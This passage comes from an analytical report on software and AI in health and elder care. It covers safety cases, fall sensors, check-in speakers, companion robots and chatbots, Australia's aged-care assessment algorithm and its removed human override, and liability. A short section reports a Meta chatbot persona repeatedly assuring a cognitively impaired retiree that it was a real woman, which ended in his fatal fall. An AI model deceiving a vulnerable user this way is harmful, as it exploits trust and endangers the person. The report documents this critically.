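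Unforeseen hazards are harder to manage. The QRISK2 fault would have appeared in a hazard log only if somebody had thought of it, and Festor and colleagues could measure only hazards that were visible in their database. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examined 13 safety cases that NHS teams had written for ordinary clinical work, such as prescribing and handovers. The teams identified a median of 22 hazards, some previously hidden. But front-line staff lacked the power to fix many of these, and managers had to choose between preventing predicted harm and dealing with problems that had already hurt patients. No list of hazards will be complete, so the owner of a safety case has to keep adding new ones as incidents and monitoring reveal them.

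There is also no conclusive evidence that safety cases improve outcomes. Sujan and Habli explain that the disasters safety cases are meant to prevent in other industries are too rare for useful statistics. Harm to patients is common enough to measure, but health care has missed at least one chance to test whether safety cases reduce it. The FDA recommended them for infusion pumps in draft guidance in 2010, but by 2021 nobody had evaluated their effect on the number of incidents. For now, the main argument for safety cases is that they are a reasonable way to organise evidence.

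Nurses and patients can't check the safety case any more than they can check the software, and for them this is the most important objection to it. The 13 documents that Liberati and colleagues examined had a median length of 43 pages including appendices, and the longest was 360 pages. But a nurse doesn't have to read such a document if qualified people with no stake in the product have tried to find fault with it and published their findings. She mainly needs a short summary of what the alarm is for, how often it is wrong and what to do when it fails.

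Publishing safety cases would also let hospitals learn from each other's doubts. Sujan and Habli found few public examples of clinical safety cases, and Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database, preferably public, of all manufacturers' reports. HSSIB, England's patient-safety investigator, supports more openness in general. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), on proposals to reform British regulation of medical AI, HSSIB agreed that patients and professionals need clear information about how AI is used and easy ways to raise concerns.

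Sujan and Habli would use safety cases mainly to improve services, at least at first, rather than require them by law. They argue that most health systems lack the conditions for compulsory safety cases to work, including a competent and independent regulator. Their caution is reasonable, since requiring safety cases without scrutinising them could produce more copied templates. But a safety case that only the hospital's own managers read does not provide assurance, because nobody else can examine the evidence.

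Small social-care providers may find this especially difficult. A care home that installs fall sensors comes under DCB0160, but it may not employ a registered professional who could act as its clinical safety officer. Oskrochi and colleagues surveyed only NHS trusts and regional health boards, so their figures don't show how many care homes have a safety case for their sensors.

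## Sensors, assistants and companions in elder care

In a hospital, the software's output usually goes to a nurse or doctor before it affects the patient. In elder care, it may go to a care worker with little training, a daughter in another city or the older person alone at home. A fault that staff on a busy ward would notice within days can last much longer in these settings.

### Fall and activity sensors

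A wearable fall sensor measures sudden movement, a pressure mat detects when someone leaves a bed or chair, and a camera system tracks posture. Activity sensors, which are simpler, record when someone moves in a room or opens a door, and send an alert when the pattern differs from the person's routine, for example when nobody has entered the kitchen by noon.

Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, tested a camera system in a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. The camera hung from the ceiling and used near-infrared light, so it worked in the dark. Software inside it tracked 18 points on the resident's body and sent an alert when their movement met its criteria for a fall. Seven residents lived with the camera for 22 to 63 days each. Two researchers who did not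 know what the system had flagged then watched the recordings and counted 74 falls.

The camera detected 39 of the 74 falls (52.7%), while staff recorded only 21 (28.4%). Of the camera's alerts, 45.3% were real falls, and there were about 0.18 false alarms per resident per day. Partway through the study, the developers updated the software because it sometimes failed to pick out the person in the infrared image or misplaced the body points. It then detected 67.6% of falls, but among different residents, so the update may not explain the improvement. All 74 falls came from six people, and one of the two reviewers worked for the company behind the home.

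Much of the other evidence comes from laboratories. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* lists wearable prototypes that researchers have tried only on simulated falls, including one that correctly classified all 105 actions staged by seven participants. In *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection*, eight participants staged 80 falls in front of a camera and on a force-sensing floor, and the system detected 72. Some slow collapses hit the floor too gently for its fixed threshold, and two people set off false alarms by lying down quickly. Such a system may miss an older person who slides off a chair.

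It is also unclear whether fall detection makes residents safer. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review of hospitals and long-term care, found no firm evidence that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. Only one of nine studies that counted falls found a significant drop. Counting falls is a slightly unfair test of a device that sends its alert after the fall, since its main benefit should be less time on the floor.

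### An illustrative home with fifty residents

Suppose a care home has 50 residents who together fall 75 times a year. Its sensors detect 90% of falls and raise 0.1 false alarms per resident per day. The last column of the table applies the rates that Kamo and colleagues measured over their whole study to the same hypothetical home.

| In one year | Illustrative sensor | Rates from the Japanese study |
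|---|---|---|
| Falls | 75 | 75 |
| Falls that trigger an alarm | 67 or 68 | about 40 |
| Falls that trigger no alarm | 7 or 8 | about 35 |
| False alarms | 1,825 | about 3,300 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 3.6% | 1.2% |

Falls are rare in this home, and this low base rate reduces the share of alarms that are real. Residents in the Japanese study each fell about once every three and a half days, compared with once every eight months here. A supplier who quoted the study's 45% to an ordinary care home would badly mislead it, even though the figure is correct.

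Staff easily notice the false alarms, because each of the five a day sends someone to a room where the resident is reading or asleep. On average, they answer 28 alarms to find one fall.

When a sensor misses a fall, its log records nothing. The resident may get up unaided and tell nobody, or a care worker may find her on the six o'clock round, help her up and write "found on floor" in the incident book. Someone would have to check the log and notice the missing alarm to trace this to the sensor. With seven or eight such falls a year spread over every shift, a given worker might come across one, and would probably put it down to bad luck.

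Complaints therefore lead the supplier to make the sensors less sensitive, because staff ask for fewer false alarms. If this halves the false alarms but lowers detection from 90% to 80%, missed falls double to 15 a year. Staff would be pleased with the change, and the incident book would look much the same.

### Voice assistants that remind and check in

A voice assistant plays a reminder or asks a question at a set time and records whether anyone replied. It can remind someone to take a pill but can't detect whether they swallowed it. When a provider uses it to check that someone is well, a missing reply is the warning sign, and the provider has to decide how long to wait before having a person call.

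*Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (Jang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-month test of such a service with 100 people in Pyeongchang, South Korea, about two thirds of whom lived alone. A smart speaker asked them simple questions every day. If someone did not respond for three days (the default setting), the system flagged the case and health-centre staff phoned during the working week. Participants could also say "Help me" at any hour to reach a control centre.

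Someone could lie on the floor for three days, so a great deal depends on the "Help me" voice command. The study couldn't establish whether it works, because staff recorded no real emergencies. The command reached the control centre three times, each time because the smart speaker had detected it by mistake.

The strain on family carers, the main measure, fell from 17.1 to 16.2 on a scale from 0 to 88. This was not statistically significant, although carers less often felt that they were the only source of support. The older people's depression and anxiety scores improved, and they used the speaker on a median of 184 days out of 214. But the study had no comparison group, and one of the researchers worked for the speaker's manufacturer. *Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults* reports that, in a study of 170 people, those who accepted a smart speaker in addition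 to a health app had no greater improvement in depression than those who declined one.

Jang and colleagues excluded about a third of their 556 candidates because of hearing loss or cognitive impairment. More than half of the participants still scored in the researchers' range for cognitive dysfunction, so the high usage is encouraging for people with mild impairment. But it isn't evidence about people who can't hear or follow the question, whose silence would be the hardest to interpret.

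### Companion robots and chatbots

A companion product responds to touch or holds a conversation. Its replies may come from a script, a language model or a person typing out of sight, and buyers should find out which.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial of 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. One group received a small talking robot for four weeks while the other waited. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the waiting group. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) was less than half the seven points the researchers had treated as meaningful when they planned the trial. Trained human operators wrote the robot's conversational replies, day and night, so the result suggests that lonely people feel somewhat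 better when somebody answers them, but it is very weak evidence for a chatbot.

There is little evidence about chatbots themselves. *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models* (Johnson, Duin and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies in the care of older people up to May 2025 and found nine, with 8 to 28 participants each. None tested whether a chatbot was effective in full operation or reported objective safety outcomes. Most used versions of GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Newer models presumably converse better, but that wouldn't show that they are safe or that any benefit lasts. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* cites research in which a talking doll reduced depressive symptoms at three months but not at six.

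The most serious risk is that a chatbot responds pleasantly to someone who is in danger. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao on questions from patients and carers. The chatbots did much better on routine education than on sudden confusion, self-neglect, suicide risk or harm from medicines. Some plausible answers understated how urgent the situation was. The benchmark doesn't show how often such answers reach older people, but if a companion chatbot asks a lonely person how she is, she may well mention that she has stopped eating.

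### When the user has dementia

People with dementia are an obvious market for all of these products, but the studies above mostly left them out. Kamo and colleagues excluded people with severe dementia, and Murayama and Takase excluded anyone with cognitive impairment. A manufacturer could cite both studies to a dementia unit even if it had never tested its product on people like the residents.

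Consent is the first difficulty. A resident may agree to a ceiling camera on Monday and have forgotten what it is by Thursday. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* notes that people's capacity to consent varies and fluctuates, so one signature at installation isn't enough.

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) shows a better approach. PARO is a robot seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke or talk to it. The researchers obtained written consent from relatives or guardians and asked residents themselves whenever possible. Staff watched how each resident reacted to the robot, left out those who disliked it and checked before each session that the others were willing. This works for a robot that staff can carry out of the room, but less well for a camera that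 a resident has forgotten about, because she can't show dislike of something she doesn't notice.

The trial compared weekly one-hour PARO sessions with three a week among 85 residents of six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. The more frequent sessions reduced the burden staff reported, but the difference in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. Every group used the robot, and the ratings came from care staff, who would have known how often residents used it.

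Faults can go unreported, as in the earlier case of Isaiah and his voice assistant. An older person may also be unable to recognise that a system is misleading them. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes how Thongbue Wongbandue exchanged romantic messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". Its messages repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address to visit. According to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*, he was a retiree with cognitive impairments who fell on his way there and died three days later. The chatbot was not made for elder care, but care residents can still use it on a phone.

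Relatives often decide for an older person, whose interests may differ from theirs. A son may want a camera because it lets him sleep, while his father would rather risk a fall than be watched undressing. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) describes research in which older people wanted an assistant to preserve their control for as long as possible and to share more information if their health declined. Families could ask about these preferences early and write down the answers, so they don't have to guess later.

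Privacy can also conflict with safety when a home needs to test a sensor. The Japanese camera processed its images locally and produced only greyscale pictures, but it still filmed four falls that happened while residents were dressing. A sensor that keeps no images would protect their dignity better, but nobody could then count the falls it missed. Kamo and colleagues could count the 35 falls their camera missed only because they kept the recordings. A home could film for a short, agreed period to test the sensor and then delete everything, but it would have to ask residents to accept more intrusion during the test so that the device could be made safer.

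### When the alternative is no check-in

Even a poor check-in may be worth having for someone who lives alone and has no visitors, because getting a call after three days of silence is much better than being found after two weeks. Older residents in *Smart Speaker–Based Applications to Support Social Connectedness in Older Adult Residents* named checking in as the most important thing a speaker could do, and one said that many people in their building had nobody to talk to. If each false alarm in the fifty-resident home takes five minutes, staff spend a little over two hours for every fall they find, which is reasonable if the resident would otherwise have lain on the floor until morning.

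The argument weakens when a provider can change the alternative to the device. A care home that trusts its sensors may drop a night round, and a council may replace a daily visit with a smart speaker. The device then has to be as good as the person it replaced, who would also have noticed an empty fridge or a swollen ankle. In workshops for Singh and Martin-Hammond's *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, nine older people and family carers saw uses for voice assistants but doubted that the assistants were enough for the complex needs of care at home. Carers in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* feared that robots would lead older people to withdraw from human company. Relatives who receive a reassuring message every day might also visit less, though none of these studies measured that.

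On this evidence, it is reasonable to add a device where there is no check-in, provided that somebody is available to respond to it. There is no good evidence for replacing a human check with a device. A provider that claims to be adding a service should therefore count visits and night rounds before and after the device is installed.

### Products that escape device regulation

In the United States, a manufacturer can avoid FDA oversight of many of these products by choosing its claims carefully. *General Wellness* (2026), which the FDA issued on 6 January, covers low-risk products intended only for wellness purposes, such as relaxation, sleep or mental acuity. A product that pierces the skin, for example, does not count as low-risk. The FDA does not intend to examine whether a covered product is a medical device or to enforce the requirements for devices, including the duty to report injuries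 and malfunctions.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, low-risk software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not legally a device. Physical wellness products, and software that links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease, go unregulated only because the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on them.

The policy names neither companion robots nor fall sensors, so one has to reason from its examples:

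- Software that plays music to "soothe and relax" is not a device. A companion robot sold to relieve stress would probably escape too.
- An app may claim that tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". A chatbot that claims to treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy.
- A fall sensor fits badly. Detecting falls is not among the listed wellness purposes, and the policy excludes alarms that call for specific clinical action. That doesn't automatically make the sensor a medical device, and a manufacturer might describe it as home-safety equipment.

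Inoue and colleagues note that PARO is FDA-certified as a class 2 medical device. A competing robotic seal sold only for relaxation might not need that certification, although the FDA tells manufacturers to consider whether it already regulates similar products.

The exemption suits a fitness tracker, whose owner will complain or stop wearing it if it fails. It is much less suitable for a companion used by someone with dementia, who may not complain and whose experience the manufacturer need not report. The FDA also warns that inclusion under the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective, so a care home should not treat a salesperson's assurance that a robot "isn't a medical device" as evidence of either. In England, the home bears some of the responsibility and should list missed falls in the hazard log required by the DCB0160 standard.

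### What a care provider can test for itself

A care home can't reproduce the Japanese study. In the fifty-resident example, filming every room for a month would capture about six falls, too few to estimate how many the sensors miss. Cheaper checks can still find specific faults.

Staff can stage falls in each room, day and night, by lowering themselves onto a mat. They should include slow slides from a chair and backward falls, since 73% of the falls that Kamo and colleagues filmed were backward. The test should end only when a care worker arrives at the door, because an alert is useless if it never reaches a handset. Staged falls are a good way to find dead sensors, blind spots and broken connections, but they don't measure accuracy well. A sensor that detects ten out of ten staged falls could still miss about 25% of such falls, and healthy staff don't fall like frail residents. The Japanese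 system's developers originally built it on simulated falls and still found new faults in real use.

A home can test a check-in service in a similar way. Someone leaves the speaker's questions unanswered and times how long it takes for a person to phone. Someone else says "Help me" quietly from the bathroom floor to check whether the service responds.

An alarm-response log should record when each alarm sounded, when somebody arrived and what they found. The home in the example would have nearly 160 entries after a month, enough for a good estimate of its false-alarm rate. The log would also show whether staff responded more slowly as they grew tired of false alarms. It can't show missed falls, because they trigger no alarm.

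For that, the home has to compare the sensor's log with the incident book, and staff should record in every entry whether an alarm sounded. Only this check can find real missed falls, but the book is a poor record. If staff noticed and wrote down only 28% of the falls that the sensors missed (a rough guide taken from the Japanese home), the book would contain about two of those falls a year instead of seven or eight. The sensors would then appear to catch 97% of falls when they actually caught 90%.

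The comparison can also make a sensor look worse than it is. In the Japanese study, staff recorded 21 falls and the camera correctly flagged 39, so at least 18 of its correct alerts had no entry in the staff's records. Anyone who relied on those records would have counted these alerts as false alarms. A care home should therefore ask the resident what happened before dismissing an alert, and look for bruises if she can't remember.

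## Overriding and contesting a decision about care

A care worker who finds a resident safely asleep can ignore a sensor's alarm. But when software decides how much help an older person gets at home, a professional who thinks the decision is wrong may have no power to change it.

Officials often say that a human takes part in care decisions made with software, which can mean several things. Human input means that a person supplies the information the software uses, for example by recording that a client can't dress alone. Override is the power to replace the software's output with one's own decision. In a review on request, the organisation responsible for a decision reconsiders it when the affected person asks. An appeal goes to somebody independent of that organisation, such as a tribunal.

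Human input by itself gives nobody power over the result. Only override lets the professional stop a wrong decision before it takes effect. Review and appeal come later and depend on the older person noticing the mistake and having the energy to complain.

### How Australia sets a level of home support

Support at Home, Australia's government-funded home care programme, began on 1 November 2025. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight levels of ongoing support, each with a quarterly budget. According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 is worth A$78,106. Someone placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

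An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital form that includes 11 clinically validated tests and questionnaires, on matters such as memory and mobility. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal files released under freedom-of-information law, describe how an algorithm then works out the level:

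1. It identifies what the person is able to do.
2. It assesses how well the person's existing help meets their needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make this person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

The result is one of the eight levels, a place in a separate programme of basic home support, or a finding that the person is ineligible. A second algorithm rates how urgently a person in Support at Home needs the money, which determines how long they wait for it.

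The algorithm uses only the answers to fixed questions. Assessors can also type notes, but The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the algorithm doesn't use them. If an assessor writes that a client's wife is about to have surgery and can't look after him, the note may shape his support plan, but the situation can't raise his level unless a fixed question covers it.

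The department says that none of this is AI, and told a reporter that it was "not aware of AI being used to conduct aged care needs assessments", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*. Most of the algorithm can fairly be called "rule-based", because it applies criteria from the Aged Care Rules 2025, but its third step uses regression equations that aren't in the Rules. An older person can't check the result whether the algorithm is called AI or rule-based.

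### Why assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

The department updated the assessors' manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. Assessors could still depart from the algorithm's result to recommend residential care or short-term support, such as the end-of-life pathway, but they had to accept the result for ongoing home support. The override function stayed in the software, but the department told assessors in the manual not to use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4, and planned to monitor its use. The department made no exception for First Nations clients, although it suggested using culturally appropriate tests within the tool.

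A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision but can't change the level either, so nobody can overrule the tool's result. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that the delegate provided "a point of check and balance" by making sure that the assessor had filled in the tool properly.

The department's reason is consistency. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the senators that under the old system people with similar needs got vastly different outcomes, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20% to 25% of home-care packages at the highest of the four levels then in use, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in need could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

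Pugh also argued that assessors had given some people more money than they needed, citing A$4 billion of unspent funds. The unspent funds are weaker evidence, because people can leave money unspent when no provider has staff to send. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, later gave much the same explanation for A$1.4 billion of underspending in the most recent financial year.

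An algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may still record different answers for the same person, and removing the override doesn't change that. About 24% of IAT assessments take place by telephone, where an assessor can't watch someone get out of a chair.

Consistent results can also be wrong. The Hindustan Times article explains that the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they receive and see which amounts lead to good outcomes. It found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Experts instead estimated how much support people who gave particular answers would need, although experts disagree about such estimates.

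The department's consultants, Taylor Fry, were also cautious. They reviewed data from a trial of 22,002 assessments that began in April 2023, and mainly considered whether the data could support a system running alongside human funding decisions. They said an important limitation of their opinion was that a person might still have the final say. Their scope did not include whether the system would be good enough to operate without that person. They also found that under 3% of participants had completed the incontinence or depression scales, probably because few met the criteria for them, and that few had taken the memory tests in the first half of the trial. They urged the department to validate the data further before acting on their advice.

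### Reviews and the changes of June and July 2026

An older person who disagrees with a level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing for a review. Pugh said the department had registered about 800 requests since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181 of these and reached a different decision in 24 (13%). Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* later reported that requests had risen nearly sixfold.

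The 13% doesn't show how often the algorithm is wrong. People who ask for a review presumably have stronger grounds for complaint than most, so 13% would be too high an estimate for everyone. But many people with a wrong level never ask for a review. The Hindustan Times article says that applicants often don't know the reasoning behind their score and that the process can be cumbersome and stressful.

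A reviewer may also have little power to change the level. The department told assessment organisations that the Rules allow no ongoing level other than the algorithm's result. If the same rule binds reviewers, they can correct a wrong answer on the form but can't change an unsuitable level that follows from correct answers. The 157 unchanged decisions could include many such cases.

The government made several changes in mid-2026 but did not restore the override. A change in June helped some people in what HelloCare (2026) called "genuinely absurd situations", but the algorithm still made the decision. From 29 June, delegates could send a finished assessment back to the assessor for correction, which the software had previously prevented. Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, called this "a potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies" (The Medical Republic, *IAT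 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*).

The correction process lets assessors fix mistakes, but it may also tempt an assessor who thinks the level is too low to change the answers until the algorithm gives a higher one. This would in effect override the algorithm without a stated reason, and it would leave false answers in the data the department uses to refine the algorithm. The delegate can see both the original and the revised result, so the department could look for assessors whose corrections nearly always raise the level.

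At the start of July the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore human override, although the governing Labor party voted against it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that Rae promised the government would devise its own solution instead. Later that month the government announced an escalation pathway, which lets assessors refer results they think are wrong to the department. Having one office decide might be more consistent than thousands of separate overrides, but it takes longer, and an older person still depends on the assessor to refer the result.

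### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate committee

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Anderson published his report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

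The investigation did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy or how often people got a wrong result. Orange City Life reports Anderson's view that many outcomes were inappropriate, but complaints can't show the error rate. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), one family told him that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs.

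Anderson's main findings concern how the department ran the system and explained it:

- The law gives assessors no authority to replace a result that they consider clinically inappropriate.
- Public information did not adequately explain how answers become a level.
- The trials and consultations that the department cited in the tool's support involved earlier versions of it and earlier legislation.
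- The department did not check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian.
- The department made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

The lapse over qualifications weakens the department's defence, because Pugh had told the Senate that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it".

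Anderson also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which an automated system miscalculated welfare debts. One was to provide plain-language explanations and a route to review, and to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

The department published information about its scoring rules on 6 October, nearly a year after the programme began. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results. He said that without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". In an internal email in October 2025, an official had written that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because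 a formula can be simple but secret, as with Epic's first sepsis model.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its escalation process, which Anderson doubted was sufficient. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year.

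In November the Senate committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations. It called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during the assessment. HeadTopics reports that senators across party lines criticised the system and argued that it often underestimates need. They may be right, but nobody has published a comparison with independent assessments that would show it. Rae replied that the government had doubled the aged care budget to A$44 billion since 2022 and that providers had been slower than expected to meet demand. He did not address who may correct a wrong level.

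### nH Predict and limits on automated denials

In Australia, everyone agrees that the algorithm sets the level, but in the US case *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the parties disagree about what role an algorithm called nH Predict played. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to refuse further cover for care that older patients needed after leaving hospital. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that this might break a contract because the plan's documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth is contesting the case.

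The court has so far ruled only on which claims may continue and what evidence UnitedHealth must produce. Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several state-law claims, but he let the claims based on the plan's terms proceed, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on nH Predict. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* says these must include records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement.

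The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that on 1 September 2026 a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the lawsuit. The company wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which limits damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs had objected that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier. At that stage they were still preparing their expert evidence, and the court had not decided whether nH Predict had wrongly ended anyone's care.

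Federal rules already limit how insurers may use such a prediction. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told them that they could use software to help predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end the care based on that prediction alone. A physician or another suitable health professional must review a denial for lack of medical necessity. A California law that took effect in 2025 similarly allows only licensed physicians and other competent health professionals to make such denials.

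These rules give clinicians a power that Australian assessors lack, but can't ensure that clinicians use it. A reviewer may approve whatever the software predicts, through automation bias or because the employer expects it. The insurer's records could show how often reviewers departed from the prediction. If they almost never did, either the predictions were excellent or the review was a formality. Finding out which would require independent clinicians to judge a sample of the same cases without seeing the predictions.

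### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

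The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's third annex. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including health care. A ward alarm that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside Article 86. A tool like Australia's may also fall outside it, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The regression equations would make that exclusion debatable, so whether an older person gets an explanation could depend on whether the tool counts as AI.

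Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to a different decision. European data-protection law goes further for significant decisions that are fully automated. Even where the law permits them, people generally have safeguards such as the right to human intervention and to contest the result. An explanation makes a challenge easier to write, but somebody still needs the power to accept the challenge. Social Mag cites France's public defender of rights, who says that human control over public algorithms must be concrete and meaningful.

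### Does an override correct errors or add bias?

Suppose an algorithm assigns 100 of 1,000 people the wrong level of care. Assessors who may override it correct half of these mistakes but also wrongly change 3% of the 900 correct levels. They remove 50 errors and add 27, so the total falls from 100 to 77. If they wrongly changed 8% of the correct levels, they would add 72 errors and the total would rise to 122.

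In general, if *e* is the algorithm's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that assessors correct and *w* the share of its correct results that they spoil, an override reduces errors when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

The result depends heavily on *e*. If the algorithm were wrong for only 20 people in 1,000, the assessors who wrongly change 3% of correct levels would remove 10 errors and add about 29. Australia's government removed the override and its critics want it restored, but neither side has published a measurement of *e*.

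The formula counts every error equally, but leaving a frail person without help at night is worse than funding an unnecessary hour of cleaning. Overrides could also reduce the total number of errors while making the system less fair, for example if assessors mostly raised levels for people whose relatives argued well.

The law could limit *w* without giving up *c*. It might allow an override only for a written clinical reason, with a second professional checking large changes. The department could then compare the overrides with other evidence:

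| Evidence | If overrides mostly correct errors | If overrides mostly add bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors re-score a random sample of overridden cases without seeing either level | They usually agree with the human's level | They usually agree with the algorithm's level |
| Override rates among assessors with similar clients | Rates are similar | A few assessors or regions account for most overrides |
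| Written reasons | The same clinical problems recur, and the tool has no question about them | Reasons are vague or unrelated to need |
| Clients with similar needs from different groups | They get similar levels | Levels differ by language, wealth or whether a relative attended |

Australia could collect some of this evidence without changing the law. Assessors could record the level they would choose before they run the algorithm. This would not change anyone's funding, and the department would learn how often its assessors disagree with the algorithm and in which direction. At the Senate hearing, its officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

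The department would need to publish why each decision changed on review or appeal. A corrected answer suggests a problem with training, while an unsuitable level based on correct answers suggests a problem with the scoring. The department should also report how long each case took and who applied, because people with dementia, poor English or no family nearby are probably the least likely to apply.

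Even complete records of appeals would leave out everyone who accepted a wrong level. Independent assessors could include them by re-scoring 400 people chosen at random from everyone assessed. If 10% had the wrong level, the estimate of that share would be accurate to within about three percentage points. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so re-scoring would add about one assessment for every 500.

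## Who answers for harm

A review can correct an older person's funding level but can't undo a death or serious injury. After serious harm, patients and families usually want someone to explain what happened, and they may need money for care.

Responsibility is the duty to do a task, such as checking a patient's breathing rate every four hours. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened when asked by someone entitled to an answer, such as a coroner, an employer or a professional regulator. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. A nurse may have to account for a late check at an inquest while her employer pays the damages. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if its engineers were careful.

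### A missed deterioration after an update

Suppose a hospital uses an alarm that scores ward patients for signs of deterioration. On a Thursday the supplier installs version 5. It is more accurate than version 4 on average, but among patients with chronic kidney disease it catches only 60% of deteriorations, compared with 80% for version 4. On Saturday night Mrs Doyle, who is 78 and has chronic kidney disease, develops an infection. Her score stays just below the alarm threshold. Her nurse, busy with another patient, does the two o'clock checks at four and finds her barely conscious. Mrs Doyle survives but can no longer live at home.

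| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its tests had shown the drop for kidney patients, but its release note gave only the better average | Held back the update, or warned hospitals and suggested a lower threshold for these patients |
| Hospital | Its nightly test on stored cases showed on Friday that scores had changed, but the warning went to a mailbox that nobody read until Monday | Returned to version 4, or told the wards to rely on NEWS over the weekend |
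| Nurse | The check was late; she had no idea that the software had changed | Asked a colleague to do the check |
| Regulator | Another hospital had reported a similar case and put it down to slow staff | Asked which version that hospital was running |

The manufacturer knew the most about the fault, while the nurse, who was closest to Mrs Doyle, knew the least. One more sentence in the manufacturer's release note could have protected patients in every hospital that used the alarm, which is a good reason to give manufacturers most of the responsibility for testing updates. The late check is still not excused, and it mattered more because the hospital was relying on regular checks to catch whatever the alarm missed.

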